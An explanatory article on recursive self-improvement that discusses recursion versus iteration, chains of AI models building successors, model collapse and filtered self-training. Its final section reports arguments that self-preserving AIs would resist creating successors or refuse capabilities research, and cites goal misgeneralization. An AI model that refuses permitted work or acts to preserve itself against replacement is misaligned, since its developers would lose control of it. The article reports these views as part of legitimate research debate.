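# Recursion and iteration in chains of AI models that design their successors

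## What recursion, iteration and an AI generation are

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that an AI system could improve itself or its successors in a way that also increases the ability to make further improvements. The simplest example is a chain of models. A company uses a language model, model 1, to help develop model 2. Model 2 then takes over that work and helps build model 3, which helps build model 4. Each model in the chain is a generation. The designer is whatever produces the next generation, whether people, models or both.

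The word "recursive" may not fit, because the chain also looks like a plain loop in which the latest model is used to build a better one and the process repeats. Engineers repeat procedures all the time without anyone expecting runaway growth, but much of the writing on recursive self-improvement (RSI) treats such growth as its natural result. Journalists often explain RSI as a loop anyway. Der Spiegel (2026), for example, described it as improvement that "proceeds in a loop". The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology and partly about how AI development works.

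### Where the chain and the phrase come from

The idea of AI models designing their successors goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

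Good had sketched the same idea six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where a good enough machine works on a better one. Neither passage describes the later steps in detail. Good remarks in the 1965 paper that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, points out that the argument implicitly depends on the design step being one that can be iterated. The word "iterated" is Ord's, and Good's statement of the argument uses neither that word nor "recursive".

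The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000. His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) already contains the idea. It calls for a "seed AI" that starts below human level, redesigns itself to be more intelligent, and then goes on "re-redesigning with that increased intelligence". Sources differ on where the exact words first appeared. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list that begins with Good, first records them in a book chapter by Yudkowsky printed in 2007. Ord credits Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), though its opening chapters use "recursive self-enhancement". The wording probably settled over a few years. It remained a specialists' term until 2026, when, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company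 DeepLearning.AI, it spread across social media after the AI company Anthropic reported on the productivity of its own engineers.

### The programmer's distinction

Programmers have used both words for much longer, with precise meanings. Iteration means running the same block of instructions again and again, usually with values that the last round left behind. Recursion means defining a function in terms of itself: to solve a problem, the function calls itself on a smaller version of the problem, until it reaches a case so small that the answer is immediate. The textbook example is the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to *n*. Here it is both ways in the language Python:

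```
def factorial_loop(n):
    result = 1
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        result = result * k
    return result

def factorial_recursive(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * factorial_recursive(n - 1)
```

For *n* = 4, the loop starts with 1 and multiplies by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, which gives 1, 2, 6 and 24. The recursive version starts with the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3. It postpones that multiplication until it has computed the factorial of 3, which in turn requires the factorial of 2, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is 1. It then does the postponed multiplications in reverse order and also gets 24.

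In programming, "recursive" describes how someone wrote a computation down, since a programmer can rewrite any loop as a recursive function and vice versa. A loop becomes a recursive function when its changing values (here the counter and the running product) become the function's inputs and the function calls itself with the updated values. A recursive function becomes a loop when the program keeps an explicit list of the calls still waiting for an answer and works through it, which is roughly what the computer does anyway when it runs recursive code. Some compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, convert a recursive function into a loop automatically when the self-call is the last thing the function does.

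The chain of models can also be described as either recursion or iteration. "Model 10 is what you get by having model 9 build a successor, and model 9 is what you get by having model 8 build one" is a recursive definition. "Start with model 1 and run the procedure nine times" is a loop. Both describe the same nine projects in the same order, so the speed and danger of the process don't depend on which description a writer uses. The loop is, if anything, more natural, because no one starts by asking for model 10 and works down.

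Mathematicians have a compact way to write any such process, the recurrence

x(n+1) = F(x(n)).

Here x(n) is the state after *n* rounds, and F is the rule that turns one state into the next. Textbooks call this a recursive definition and then evaluate it with a loop. The sequence's behavior depends on F. If F doubles its input, starting at 1 gives 2, 4, 8, 16, growing without limit. If F halves its input and adds 1, starting at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2 but never passing it. The number 2 is a fixed point of that rule, a value that F returns unchanged.

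Software offers a case of the second kind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines an optimizing compiler that processes its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. These figures are illustrative. The gains run out because the faster compiler still looks for the same kinds of savings, which it has already found.

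For a chain of AI models, x can stand for the model itself or for a number that measures its ability. Ord uses the number and writes each new ability as the old one plus a gain that depends on the old one: x(n+1) = x(n) + f(x(n)). The index *n* counts generations and does not measure the time between them.

### What a generation is made of

People write only a small part of a language model by hand. The rest is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. The weights start out random, and developers find good values for them by training. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training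 on conversations, problems and scored attempts turns the resulting text predictor into a model that can answer questions or carry out tasks.

Training is itself a recurrence, since each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. It improves the model a great deal, but the rule that updates the weights typically stays the same throughout, and hardly anyone would call a single training run recursive self-improvement.

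Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. A released model that solves a hard problem keeps the same weights unless somebody includes the solution in a later round of training, so progress comes in steps. A new generation is a new set of weights, which developers get either by training the old weights further or by training from scratch with different code, different data or more computing power. A successor trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor. Model 1 can contribute to model 2 only through the materials and methods used to make model 2.

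It can do so in several ways, and the most visible is by writing code. A training run depends on a lot of ordinary software to prepare data, divide the work among thousands of chips and recover from failures, and a model that can program can write much of it. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's own figure that its model Claude authors 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. This figure measures who typed the code. The share of the design work that models do on their successors is a different question and harder to answer, because a model can write every line of a training program whose ideas all came from a person.

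An earlier model can also supply training data for its successor, either by writing worked solutions and sample conversations or by removing wrong or useless material from existing text. It can also grade the successor's work. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the new model makes many attempts at a task, and a score determines which attempts the training reinforces. A program can score a sum or a piece of code automatically, but no such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so an earlier model can score those instead.

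AI can make a more ambitious contribution by doing research. An AI agent can propose a change to the training recipe, test it on a small model and keep it if the results improve. Ord cites Andrej Karpathy's *Autoresearch* project of 2026 as an example of AI running such experiments. He also gives two older cases in which machine learning found something that AI development could use. In 2016 it found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, so even a small saving there is useful.

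Chip design is a slow loop. A model helps lay out a better chip, a factory makes it, a data center installs it, and only then does a later model train on it. Ord's estimates of the time for one pass through these loops range from decades for a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips, to months for a better training method, to seconds for a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools.

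These contributions affect the successor in different ways. Data and grades shape its weights directly, while code and experiments change the procedure that produces the weights. A faster chip may only let the same procedure finish sooner or run at a larger scale. Some people would count only some of these contributions as recursion, because they think recursion requires outputs to come back as inputs.

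### Fixed and changing designers

In the recurrence, F stands for everything that turns one generation into the next. Suppose a team of programmers improves a chess program every year by the same methods. The program gets stronger, but it has no part in designing its next version, and the team applies the same F each time. That is a fixed designer. In the chain of AI models as people usually imagine it, the product of one round does the designing in the next. The rule then needs a number of its own,

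x(n+1) = Fₙ(x(n)),

because model 1 supplies the first F, model 2 supplies the second, and each F is in part the work of the one before it. That is a changing designer.

Yudkowsky drew this distinction before the phrase RSI existed. In a 1998 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky argued that explosive growth could come from the interaction between an AI's list of ideas and the thinker that produces the list. Each jump in intelligence lets the AI produce a new list, and if it cannot, progress has stalled. A later post, Yudkowsky (2002), calls a process "weakly" self-improving if an outside improver, already powerful, works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. In the evolution of early humans, for example, genes accumulated while natural selection kept its basic character, and in the growth of culture, knowledge accumulated while the human brain stayed the same. In "strongly"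 self-improving processes, the improver also becomes more powerful. Yampolskiy likewise requires that the system gets "better at getting better". The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, also uses the example of human progress, and concludes that it has so far been self-improvement of a kind, but not recursive.

The growth curve does not always distinguish recursion from iteration. A fixed designer whose methods add a tenth to whatever they are applied to will take a program from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1. A series of models that starts at 100, in which each model builds a successor a tenth more able than itself, will follow the same curve. An observer could tell the two apart only by looking at who or what did the work. Yudkowsky's post also describes both of its weak processes as roughly exponential, since knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire even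 for an unchanging brain. The LessWrong wiki says that plain self-improvement can give a linear series of gains while improvement of the improver makes each step exponentially larger, but this cannot be right as a general rule.

Most real cases are mixed. Yampolskiy does not call it self-improvement when human scientists use better and better software to build better and better AI, because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. That seems too strict if the designer includes both the scientists and their software. A researcher with a strong coding model can try things they could not try without it, so part of the designer has changed and part has not. Ord counts such cases as recursive self-improvement (RSI) even where people still do almost all the work. A single system can also be mixed. An agent can repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen, though Ord thinks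 it very unlikely that this alone would take off.

Treating the model and its designer as one state turns the changing F into a single fixed rule, in which the current designer produces a model that becomes the next designer. A recursive function can be rewritten as a loop in much the same way. An experiment could still detect whether the designer had improved. In the tenth round, model 1 would replace model 10 as the designer, with the same people, data and chips as before. If model 11 were just as good and arrived just as soon, the designer was effectively fixed, however many generations had passed. If model 11 were worse or arrived later, the earlier rounds had improved the models' ability to design their successors, as well as the models themselves.

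## The claim that recursion requires feeding outputs back as inputs

Popular explanations of RSI often place the recursion in the flow of outputs. The newsletter Turing Post, for example, finds it where the outputs of one generation of AI systems help to create the next, with less and less human involvement. Someone who doubts that a chain of models is recursive can accept this explanation and turn it into an argument:

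1. A process is recursive only if its output returns as its input.
2. In a chain, each model builds a separate model and never takes its own output back.
3. So a chain of models is iteration and not recursion.

The first premise does not match how programmers use the word "recursion". The factorial loop is iterative, yet it feeds its running product back in every round. In the recursive version, no call receives its own result. The call for the factorial of 4, for example, receives the factorial of 3 from a separate call.

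Feeding outputs back as inputs is therefore, if anything, a mark of iteration. Another Turing Post article explains "recursive" as feeding the results of one research cycle into the next, but it explains iterating as repeating the research loop while learning from each attempt, which also carries results forward. Without any such feedback, a chain of models would be plain repetition, like rolling a die, where no roll depends on the one before, and so it would not be iteration in the mathematician's sense either.

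The two premises also differ in subject, since premise 1 is about a process and premise 2 is about a single model. Model 1 never receives model 2 as an input, but the development process that produced model 2 may well use it in the next round.

The argument still has some merit, because people who say outputs are fed back usually mean it more loosely than a programmer would. In a research note on the economics of RSI, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, finds that everyone who uses the term agrees on one point, that it refers to feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models. This feedback can happen in several ways, and premise 2 is true of only some of them.

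### Data, material and designer

Developers can feed a model's text back as training data, for example by training model 2 on worked solutions that model 1 wrote. They can also take model 1's weights and train them further. Or the finished model can act as the designer and produce the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists both training on self-generated data and conducting AI research as ways AI systems take part in their own improvement. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a model's output going into a later model.

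If "output" means the model as material, premise 2 is true of any chain whose developers train each successor from scratch. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, gives GPT-5 training GPT-6 as an example and calls it "easy RSI". In "hard RSI", GPT-5 would turn itself into something else while keeping all the information in its weights. The contrast raises the question of whether a successor is the same self. Whatever the answer, premise 2 is false when developers continue training the old weights, because they put the finished model back in as material.

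If "output" means the model as designer, premise 2 is false of every chain in which models do the designing, because the first round produces model 2 and the second round uses model 2 to produce model 3. If "output" means text used as training data, whether premise 2 is true depends on the developers, who may train model 2 on a great deal of model 1's writing or use model 1 only to write software.

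The difference between material and designer matters most for the larger debate, because outputs can keep returning as material while the designer stays the same. Yudkowsky's example of evolution is of this kind. Genes hardly ever change how natural selection works, though his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* lists sexual recombination and the invention of cells and DNA as exceptions. Yudkowsky thinks biologists divide the history of life around such events because the events changed how selection itself works.

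One objection is that something always stays fixed. Even an AI that rewrote all its own code would still run on some machine, under the same laws of physics. Yudkowsky answers that such a fixed layer would do none of the optimizing. The relevant question is whether the part that searches for improvements can itself be improved. This is a clearer test than whether outputs are fed back as inputs, and it again distinguishes a fixed designer from a changing one.

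A 2026 essay on Phil Schmid's website, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, applies a similar test to language models. Models have long learned from their own outputs, but researchers still choose the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the tests, so this feedback does not change the training process itself. The essay sets a stricter requirement than Yudkowsky does, counting a system as recursive only if it also gets better at judging its results, so that later rounds face a harder test that it still cannot cheat. This seems too strict. A model could become much better at finding ways to speed up training even if the same timing test measured every speedup. That would meet the essay's own definition, which requires only a lasting change that improves both a system's performance and its ability to produce later improvements.

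### Two functions that call each other

Premise 2 looks at one model at a time, and programming has a standard example of why that can mislead:

```
def f(x):
    return g(x)

def g(x):
    return f(x)
```

When two functions call each other, programmers call this mutual recursion, even if neither function calls itself. If f calls g and g calls f with no stopping condition, running f(0) starts a chain of calls that continues until the computer reaches its limit on unfinished calls and stops with an error. Mutual recursion can also be useful. A function that tests whether a number is even can call a second function to test whether the number below it is odd, and the second can call the first in the same way, until they reach 0. The recursion belongs to the pair, so checking each function for a call to itself would miss it.

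Two AI systems could improve each other without either modifying itself or needing to have that as a goal. Suppose the first uses the second for some task and adjusts the second's code to make it better at that task, while the second relies on the first for something else and adjusts it in return. If the adjustments also make each system better at adjusting the other, the pair is improving its own ability to improve. A rule that forbade every AI system to edit its own code would not prevent this.

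Mutual recursion does not by itself show that a chain of models is recursive. In the mutually recursive pair, the effect of a change returns to the system that made it. In a chain, model 1 helps build model 2 and then has no further role, and nothing model 2 does improves model 1. The job of designing recurs, passing from one model to the next. The example does show that premise 2 is about too small a unit, since a system can be recursive even if no member ever takes its own output back.

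Recursive calls and self-modification also need not go together. A program can rewrite its own source code, compile it and start the new version, which looks much like a function calling itself. Other programs change themselves without such a call. A Lisp program can hold a reference to its own structure in memory and edit it there. A Perl program can replace functions in the table where it looks them up as it runs, and a Prolog program can add new rules to those it is already using.

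Programs that receive their own outputs as inputs can differ in how much of themselves those outputs can change. One logic program might rewrite only its stored facts, another might add rules, a third might delete rules, and a fourth might change the logic by which it draws conclusions. All general-purpose programming languages can compute the same things, given enough time and memory, but it is not obvious that these four programs have equal power to improve themselves.

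### What happens when a model's text comes back

Text is the clearest case of an output returning as an input. This can happen unplanned, because people publish model-written text on the web and developers collect web text for training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a series of models, each trained on text from the one before. They found that the models lose information about the original data, which they called model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases, and later its outputs narrow to a range that bears little resemblance to what people wrote.

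Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a word makes up 1 percent of a text, and a perfect model of that text writes 100 words. The chance that the rare word never appears is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. If the next model is trained only on those 100 words, it cannot learn the missing word, and neither can its successors. Common words can disappear in the same way, only more slowly, and eventually a single word is left. Real models also add errors, because no network fits its data perfectly.

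Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on real text, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 115 to 34. They then cut the text into blocks, had the model write a continuation of each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations did worse on real text. They mostly wrote sentences that the first model would have given a high probability, along with a growing number that it would never have produced. Given a passage on medieval church towers, a model one generation later placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

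The result became famous as a forecast that training on the web would ruin AI, but the experiment does not show that much. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity in the OPT-125m runs rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. They read 28 papers on collapse and found eight definitions of it, which sometimes contradict one another. In one case, the error in a series of image models doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. One team called this collapse because it counted any drop in quality, while another said there was no collapse because the error had stopped growing.

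Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the best-known results depend on discarding all earlier data after each round, which no AI company does. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares discarding the earlier data with keeping it. In the simple linear models it analyzes, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data. If the synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead, the error stays below a fixed and fairly small limit.

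The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a model that only estimates an average. Each new batch of numbers scatters around the latest estimate, and the batch's own average misses that estimate by a small amount whose expected square is *e*. If each generation discards the old numbers, the misses add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100*e*. If each generation adds its batch to a growing pool, the second batch is half of the pool when it is added, the third is a third, and so on, so the batches contribute *e*, *e*/4, *e*/9 and so on to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.645, so the expected squared error stays below 1.645*e* however long the chain gets.

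Later research has mostly been about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this result. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies models that mix their predecessors' output with newly collected real data, and derives a threshold for the new data's weight in training above which there is no collapse. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a little synthetic data can do some harm without starting an unlimited decline.

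All of these set-ups feed the models' outputs back as inputs. Depending on what else is in the training data, quality may decline without limit, settle somewhat below where it began, or hardly change. Feeding outputs back is therefore not enough to produce improvement, let alone recursive self-improvement.

### Text that something has checked

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, using a program, a person or another model to reject bad samples. In one experiment in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image-generating network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own pictures. The digits degenerated without a filter, but with one they became sharper, until they looked about as good as those from a network trained on all 60,000 pictures in the collection.

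Their mathematical analysis explains both the gain and its limit. The model is trying to learn some true set of values, and the verifier has its own estimate of those values, which may be slightly off. The verifier only accepts or rejects each sample, according to how well the sample agrees with its estimate. At first this filtering removes a lot of random error, so the model improves. Over many rounds, though, the model's values converge to the verifier's estimate, which is the fixed point of the recurrence. A stricter verifier changes how fast the values converge but not where they end up. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may even reverse.

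The model's text thus carries information that comes from somewhere else. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a language model that learns only to match its own output degenerates, while training with an outside anchor follows different long-run dynamics.

The outside help can be modest. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained very small language models on easy problems with correct answers, then had them answer slightly harder ones. The models' answers became training data for the next round, in which the problems were slightly harder again. One model first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first to make carrying easier. After training on its own answers, one more digit at a time, it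 could add numbers of up to 100 digits with almost no mistakes.

That worked without any filter. But for ordinary addition, multiplication and finding paths through mazes, unfiltered training broke down, because wrong answers in one round produced a worse model, which gave still more wrong answers in the next. The multiplication models started with numbers of up to five digits, and after seven unfiltered rounds, only 13.7 percent of their answers to six-digit by six-digit problems were right.

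The researchers then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them produced it. They also threw out suspiciously short answers, since the models' most common mistake was to skip steps. With both filters, neither of which uses the correct answers, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31.

Voting works because each problem has many possible wrong answers. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the average model was right 31 percent of the time, but 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were right. If the five models made their mistakes independently, at least four would find the right answer on only about 3.5 percent of problems, and they would agree on the same wrong answer far less often. The vote would discard most problems and leave a small set of mostly correct answers to learn from.

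In a blog post on the paper titled *Recursive Improvement*, Tim Kellogg first thought of the singularity but then rejected the idea. The method needs problems that have clear answers and get harder in small steps, which creative writing doesn't offer. Kellogg also notes that an ability must already exist in some form before the process can extend it.

The experiment still shows that a model can learn to do new things by training on its own output. In some of the tasks, the difficulty of the problems the models could solve grew exponentially from round to round. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on what counts as the designer. The model's only job in producing its successor is to answer the practice problems, and it gets better at that job. People wrote the program that sets the problems, the schedule of difficulty, the filters and the training procedure, and none of these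 change as the model improves. Learning to multiply nine-digit numbers instead of five-digit ones does not make a model better at devising a filter.

Training a model on text that models wrote can improve it without making it much better at designing its successor. A model can also become a better designer without such training. The essay on Schmid's website describes AlphaEvolve, a system that alters programs, scores them automatically and keeps the best. It made one of the programs used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Later Gemini models can benefit from the faster program even if they train on nothing that a model wrote.

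RSI does require each new model to help design its successor. If a more able model does none of the work on its successor, its extra ability has no effect on the next improvement. Doing that work is not sufficient for RSI, because a model can take over the designing and be no better at it than the model it replaced.

### A stricter definition

Don Gaconnet (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the three-step argument by a different route. Gaconnet holds that AI improves itself through feedback within a fixed architecture, that this is not recursion, and that the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore rests on a category error. This relies on Gaconnet's definition in *The Law of Recursion* (2026), where every exchange follows a path through seven points, from the inside of one system, across its boundary and a shared medium, to the inside of another. Each passage must also rewrite the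 structure it travels through, and *Recursive Sciences* (2026), Gaconnet's archive of related work, states that "No rewriting means no recursive exchange."

The recursive factorial function, a textbook case of recursion, fails this test because it runs the same instructions at every call and rewrites none of them. Yet the archive lists computational recursion among the things the law covers. Nuclear fusion passes, because protons turn into helium. The definition therefore differs from what programmers mean by recursion. A chain of AI models could meet the rewriting condition, since a model can change the training code and developers can give a successor a different architecture. Whether this happens depends on the particular models, and the definition cannot settle it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines, so a definition of recursion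 cannot refute it.

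## Whether building a successor is improving oneself

An AI system could produce a more capable system by editing the code it is running on, by altering its own weights or architecture while keeping its memories and goals, or by training a different model from scratch. Hardly anyone objects to calling it self-improvement when a program makes a helpful edit to its own code. People dispute whether the term also covers training another model, because the trainer itself does not improve.

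The strictest design for a self-editing program is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as free to rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents a working program that needs no such proof. It edits its own codebase to become cheaper, faster and better at benchmarks. This codebase is the scaffold around a language model, so the model's weights stayed the same while the program's score on a sample of real software bugs rose from 17 to 53 percent.

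### Easy and hard RSI

*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between building a successor, which it calls "easy" recursive self-improvement (RSI), and building a new version of oneself, which it calls "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace a company's human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI creates a version of itself that has exactly the same memories and goals but needs less computing power or data. The author's example of hard RSI, which the post calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one standard type of component in its network with a very different type and is somehow undamaged. The author suspects that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks.

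One commenter did not see how creating "a new version of itself" differs from creating a successor. The author replied that memories and goals survive in hard RSI, while in easy RSI model A trains model B from scratch. This answer conflates how the new system is made with what carries over to it. A model could edit its own weights and lose half of what it knew, or train a new model that ends up with much the same knowledge and goals.

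With software, editing oneself and building a successor can produce the same file. Suppose a model copies its weights, changes the copy and runs it. If someone then deletes the original, the result is the same as if the model had edited itself in place. If the original stays on a disk, the new model looks more like a successor, but its abilities are the same.

Another commenter offers an in-between case from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about a series of models called Agents. Agent-2 might become Agent-3 by adding extra weights, all set to zero, which training would then gradually change. If the zeros contribute nothing, adding them doesn't change the model's behavior, and each later training step changes the model only slightly, so no step marks the point where Agent-2 ends and Agent-3 begins. The commenter calls this something like "medium RSI".

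### Software, research and internals

It is often more useful to ask which part of the system improves. A common division separates the software around a model, the research process that produces models, and the model's internals. Better software can split a task into more sensible steps or give the model better tools, and these gains can come quickly because they mostly require engineering. Better research methods need computing power, data and time for testing before they lead to a better model. Deliberately changing a model's internals would require understanding its network well enough to redesign parts of its reasoning, and nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to do that. The boundary between software and research is blurry because improving the software also takes ideas and testing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, uses a finer scale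 that runs from a system's outputs through its weights to the procedures that update the system.

*Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, a forum post, distinguishes AI that takes over ordinary AI research from AI that works on its own thinking. Its author expects research results to transfer easily between models and companies, while an AI's improvements to its own thinking might not transfer to another model, or even to another running copy of the same one.

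In a chain of models, the changes that most clearly count as self-improvement may be the least likely to reach later generations. A repair to one small circuit in model 2 may be useless to model 3 if developers train model 3 from scratch, while a better training method can help model 3, model 4 and a competitor's models too.

### The case for a narrow meaning

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that automated AI research is not recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the original sense. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. OpenAI has described RSI as its goal and projected full AI researchers by 2028, but by Lermen's standard this is a plan to automate research, not RSI.

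The narrow meaning comes from the idea of a seed AI. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles any other programming problem, except that the AI's own memory runs on such an algorithm, so the AI can install the solution in itself and start on the next problem with a better memory. Scientists have never been able to improve their own brains in this way.

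Keeping the meanings apart helps people judge how quickly improvement could happen. An AI that edits its own source code could run the new version almost at once, while a company that trains a successor may need months and a great deal of money. If people expected an explosion because they pictured quick edits, calling a series of slow training projects by the same name can make those projects seem faster than they are.

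Neural networks also fit the seed AI picture badly. What a network knows and how it reasons are mixed together in the same weights, not separated into labeled modules that a programmer could replace one at a time. Even an expert usually has to run a training program to find out which changes to the weights would help.

One reply is that weights are more like compiled code, and that a model's real source code is its training program, architecture and data. An AI can rewrite these as it would any other software, but the rewrite has no effect until someone runs the training again, and that run produces a successor. AI-written code can therefore improve AI, but the AI that writes it is not editing itself.

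Better tools for understanding networks could change this. An AI that could read its own circuits might check millions of them and adjust each one slightly, and AI is well suited to such repetitive work.

### The case for a broad meaning

Ord uses the term "very inclusively" to cover both an AI that takes its own files as input and improves them and an AI that builds an entirely new system. It also covers cases where the gains soon taper off. This breadth suits Ord's aim of modelling how ability grows with each pass around the loop, because that growth does not depend on whether the new system overwrites the old one's files.

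The broad meaning is also closer to Good's original idea, since his ultraintelligent machine designs better machines and doesn't have to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the same interpretation of Good and adds that AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment can share the work of recursive improvement. Lermen may be right about what Yudkowsky meant by the phrase, but the idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the phrase.

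A definition can also leave out the self. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each model to help produce a successor that is better at making the next improvement. The successor must make a comparable improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a greater one with the same resources. If this holds over several generations, the process counts as recursive self-improvement, even if the models share no weights, memories or goals.

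An AI can also become more effective without changing itself. A person who wants to start work earlier can train to run to the office faster or start working from home, but only the training changes the person. Similarly, an AI could build a second system and transfer its resources to that system, or change its surroundings so that its existing abilities achieve more.

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety, makes a similar point about people. They cannot modify their own brain functions, so they built calculators. An AI barred from editing itself could likewise build tools to think with.

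The Arbital page considers powerful AIs that people build from algorithms they understand and prevent from modifying themselves. A commenter there sees no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing AI. The distinction matters, according to a reply, because people may lose track of how the system works. One could call a network in training "self-improving", but people still understand the algorithm. The problem arises when AIs create algorithms that people can no longer inspect and control with their existing methods.

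That distinction is useful, but it is about human understanding, not the self. A successor with an unfamiliar design could be on the dangerous side, and a small edit to an AI's own code could be on the safe side.

### When the self is a company

In practice, a model works with a company's staff, other models and a lot of ordinary software to build its successor. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that the single self-modifying entity belongs to "AGI mythology" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Drexler describes a system of many specialized tools that remove tedious work from research, which frees researchers to build better tools.

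Researchers once had to derive by hand the formulas a training program uses to adjust each weight. Software such as Theano automated that work and made the field accessible to far more people. Newer tools choose training settings, search for network designs and write faster code for chips. Many of these tools are AI systems that the same research improves. Drexler expects that removing one bottleneck would bring only a small gain but removing them all would bring a revolution, and no single tool has to be generally intelligent for this to happen.

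If improvement belongs to the system as a whole, the self that improves could be a company, the lineage of models, or the whole field. A company keeps its code, its data and most of its staff when it replaces its models, so when model 1 helps the company build model 2, the company has improved itself. The field could also count as a self because companies learn from each other's published work. In each case, a chain of models can be self-improvement even though no model in it improves itself.

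However, if the "self" is defined broadly enough, any science whose members invent better instruments counts as improving itself, which makes the term too easy to satisfy. Drexler writes that AI already recursively improves, but the essay's examples show only that tools have made research faster, not that each round of tools makes the next easier to achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that more AI involvement in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

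### Whether the successor shares its maker's goals

The post on easy and hard RSI also claims that hard RSI carries no danger of the new system having the wrong goals (misalignment), because the AI only modifies itself. In easy RSI, the successor may have different goals, so a less able AI that seeks to preserve itself would have a reason to help people slow down and solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals.

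David Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that models "are not actually self-improving, they are just creating future replacements", and that a company will discard each model as soon as it has a better one.

The claim about hard RSI is true only because the definition requires the goals to stay the same. An AI about to edit itself would still have to know that the edit would leave its goals intact. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that knowing this is about as difficult for an AI as it is for people. Salib writes of AIs that "fear" improvement, meaning only that goal-seeking systems would act as if they feared it.

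Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and could create a more capable AI. Suppose it copies its own objective into the new AI, and that objective credits each system only for the clips it makes itself. The new AI is then a stronger rival for the same metal. If the objective instead counts every paper clip in the universe, the two AIs have the same goal and this problem disappears.

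A system may not learn the goal that its training rewards. For example, the original AI may have learned to value bending metal into clip shapes, because bending earned the reward. Further training may then reward casting clips from molten metal, which is more efficient, and produce a system that values casting. The new system would be a failure by the original AI's goal, even though it scores higher in training.

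This could happen whether the AI trains a separate system or retrains itself. Salib concludes that an AI in this position should neither create such a system nor become one.

Researchers have seen this kind of mismatch in practice. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys where there were always more chests than keys. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were worthless.

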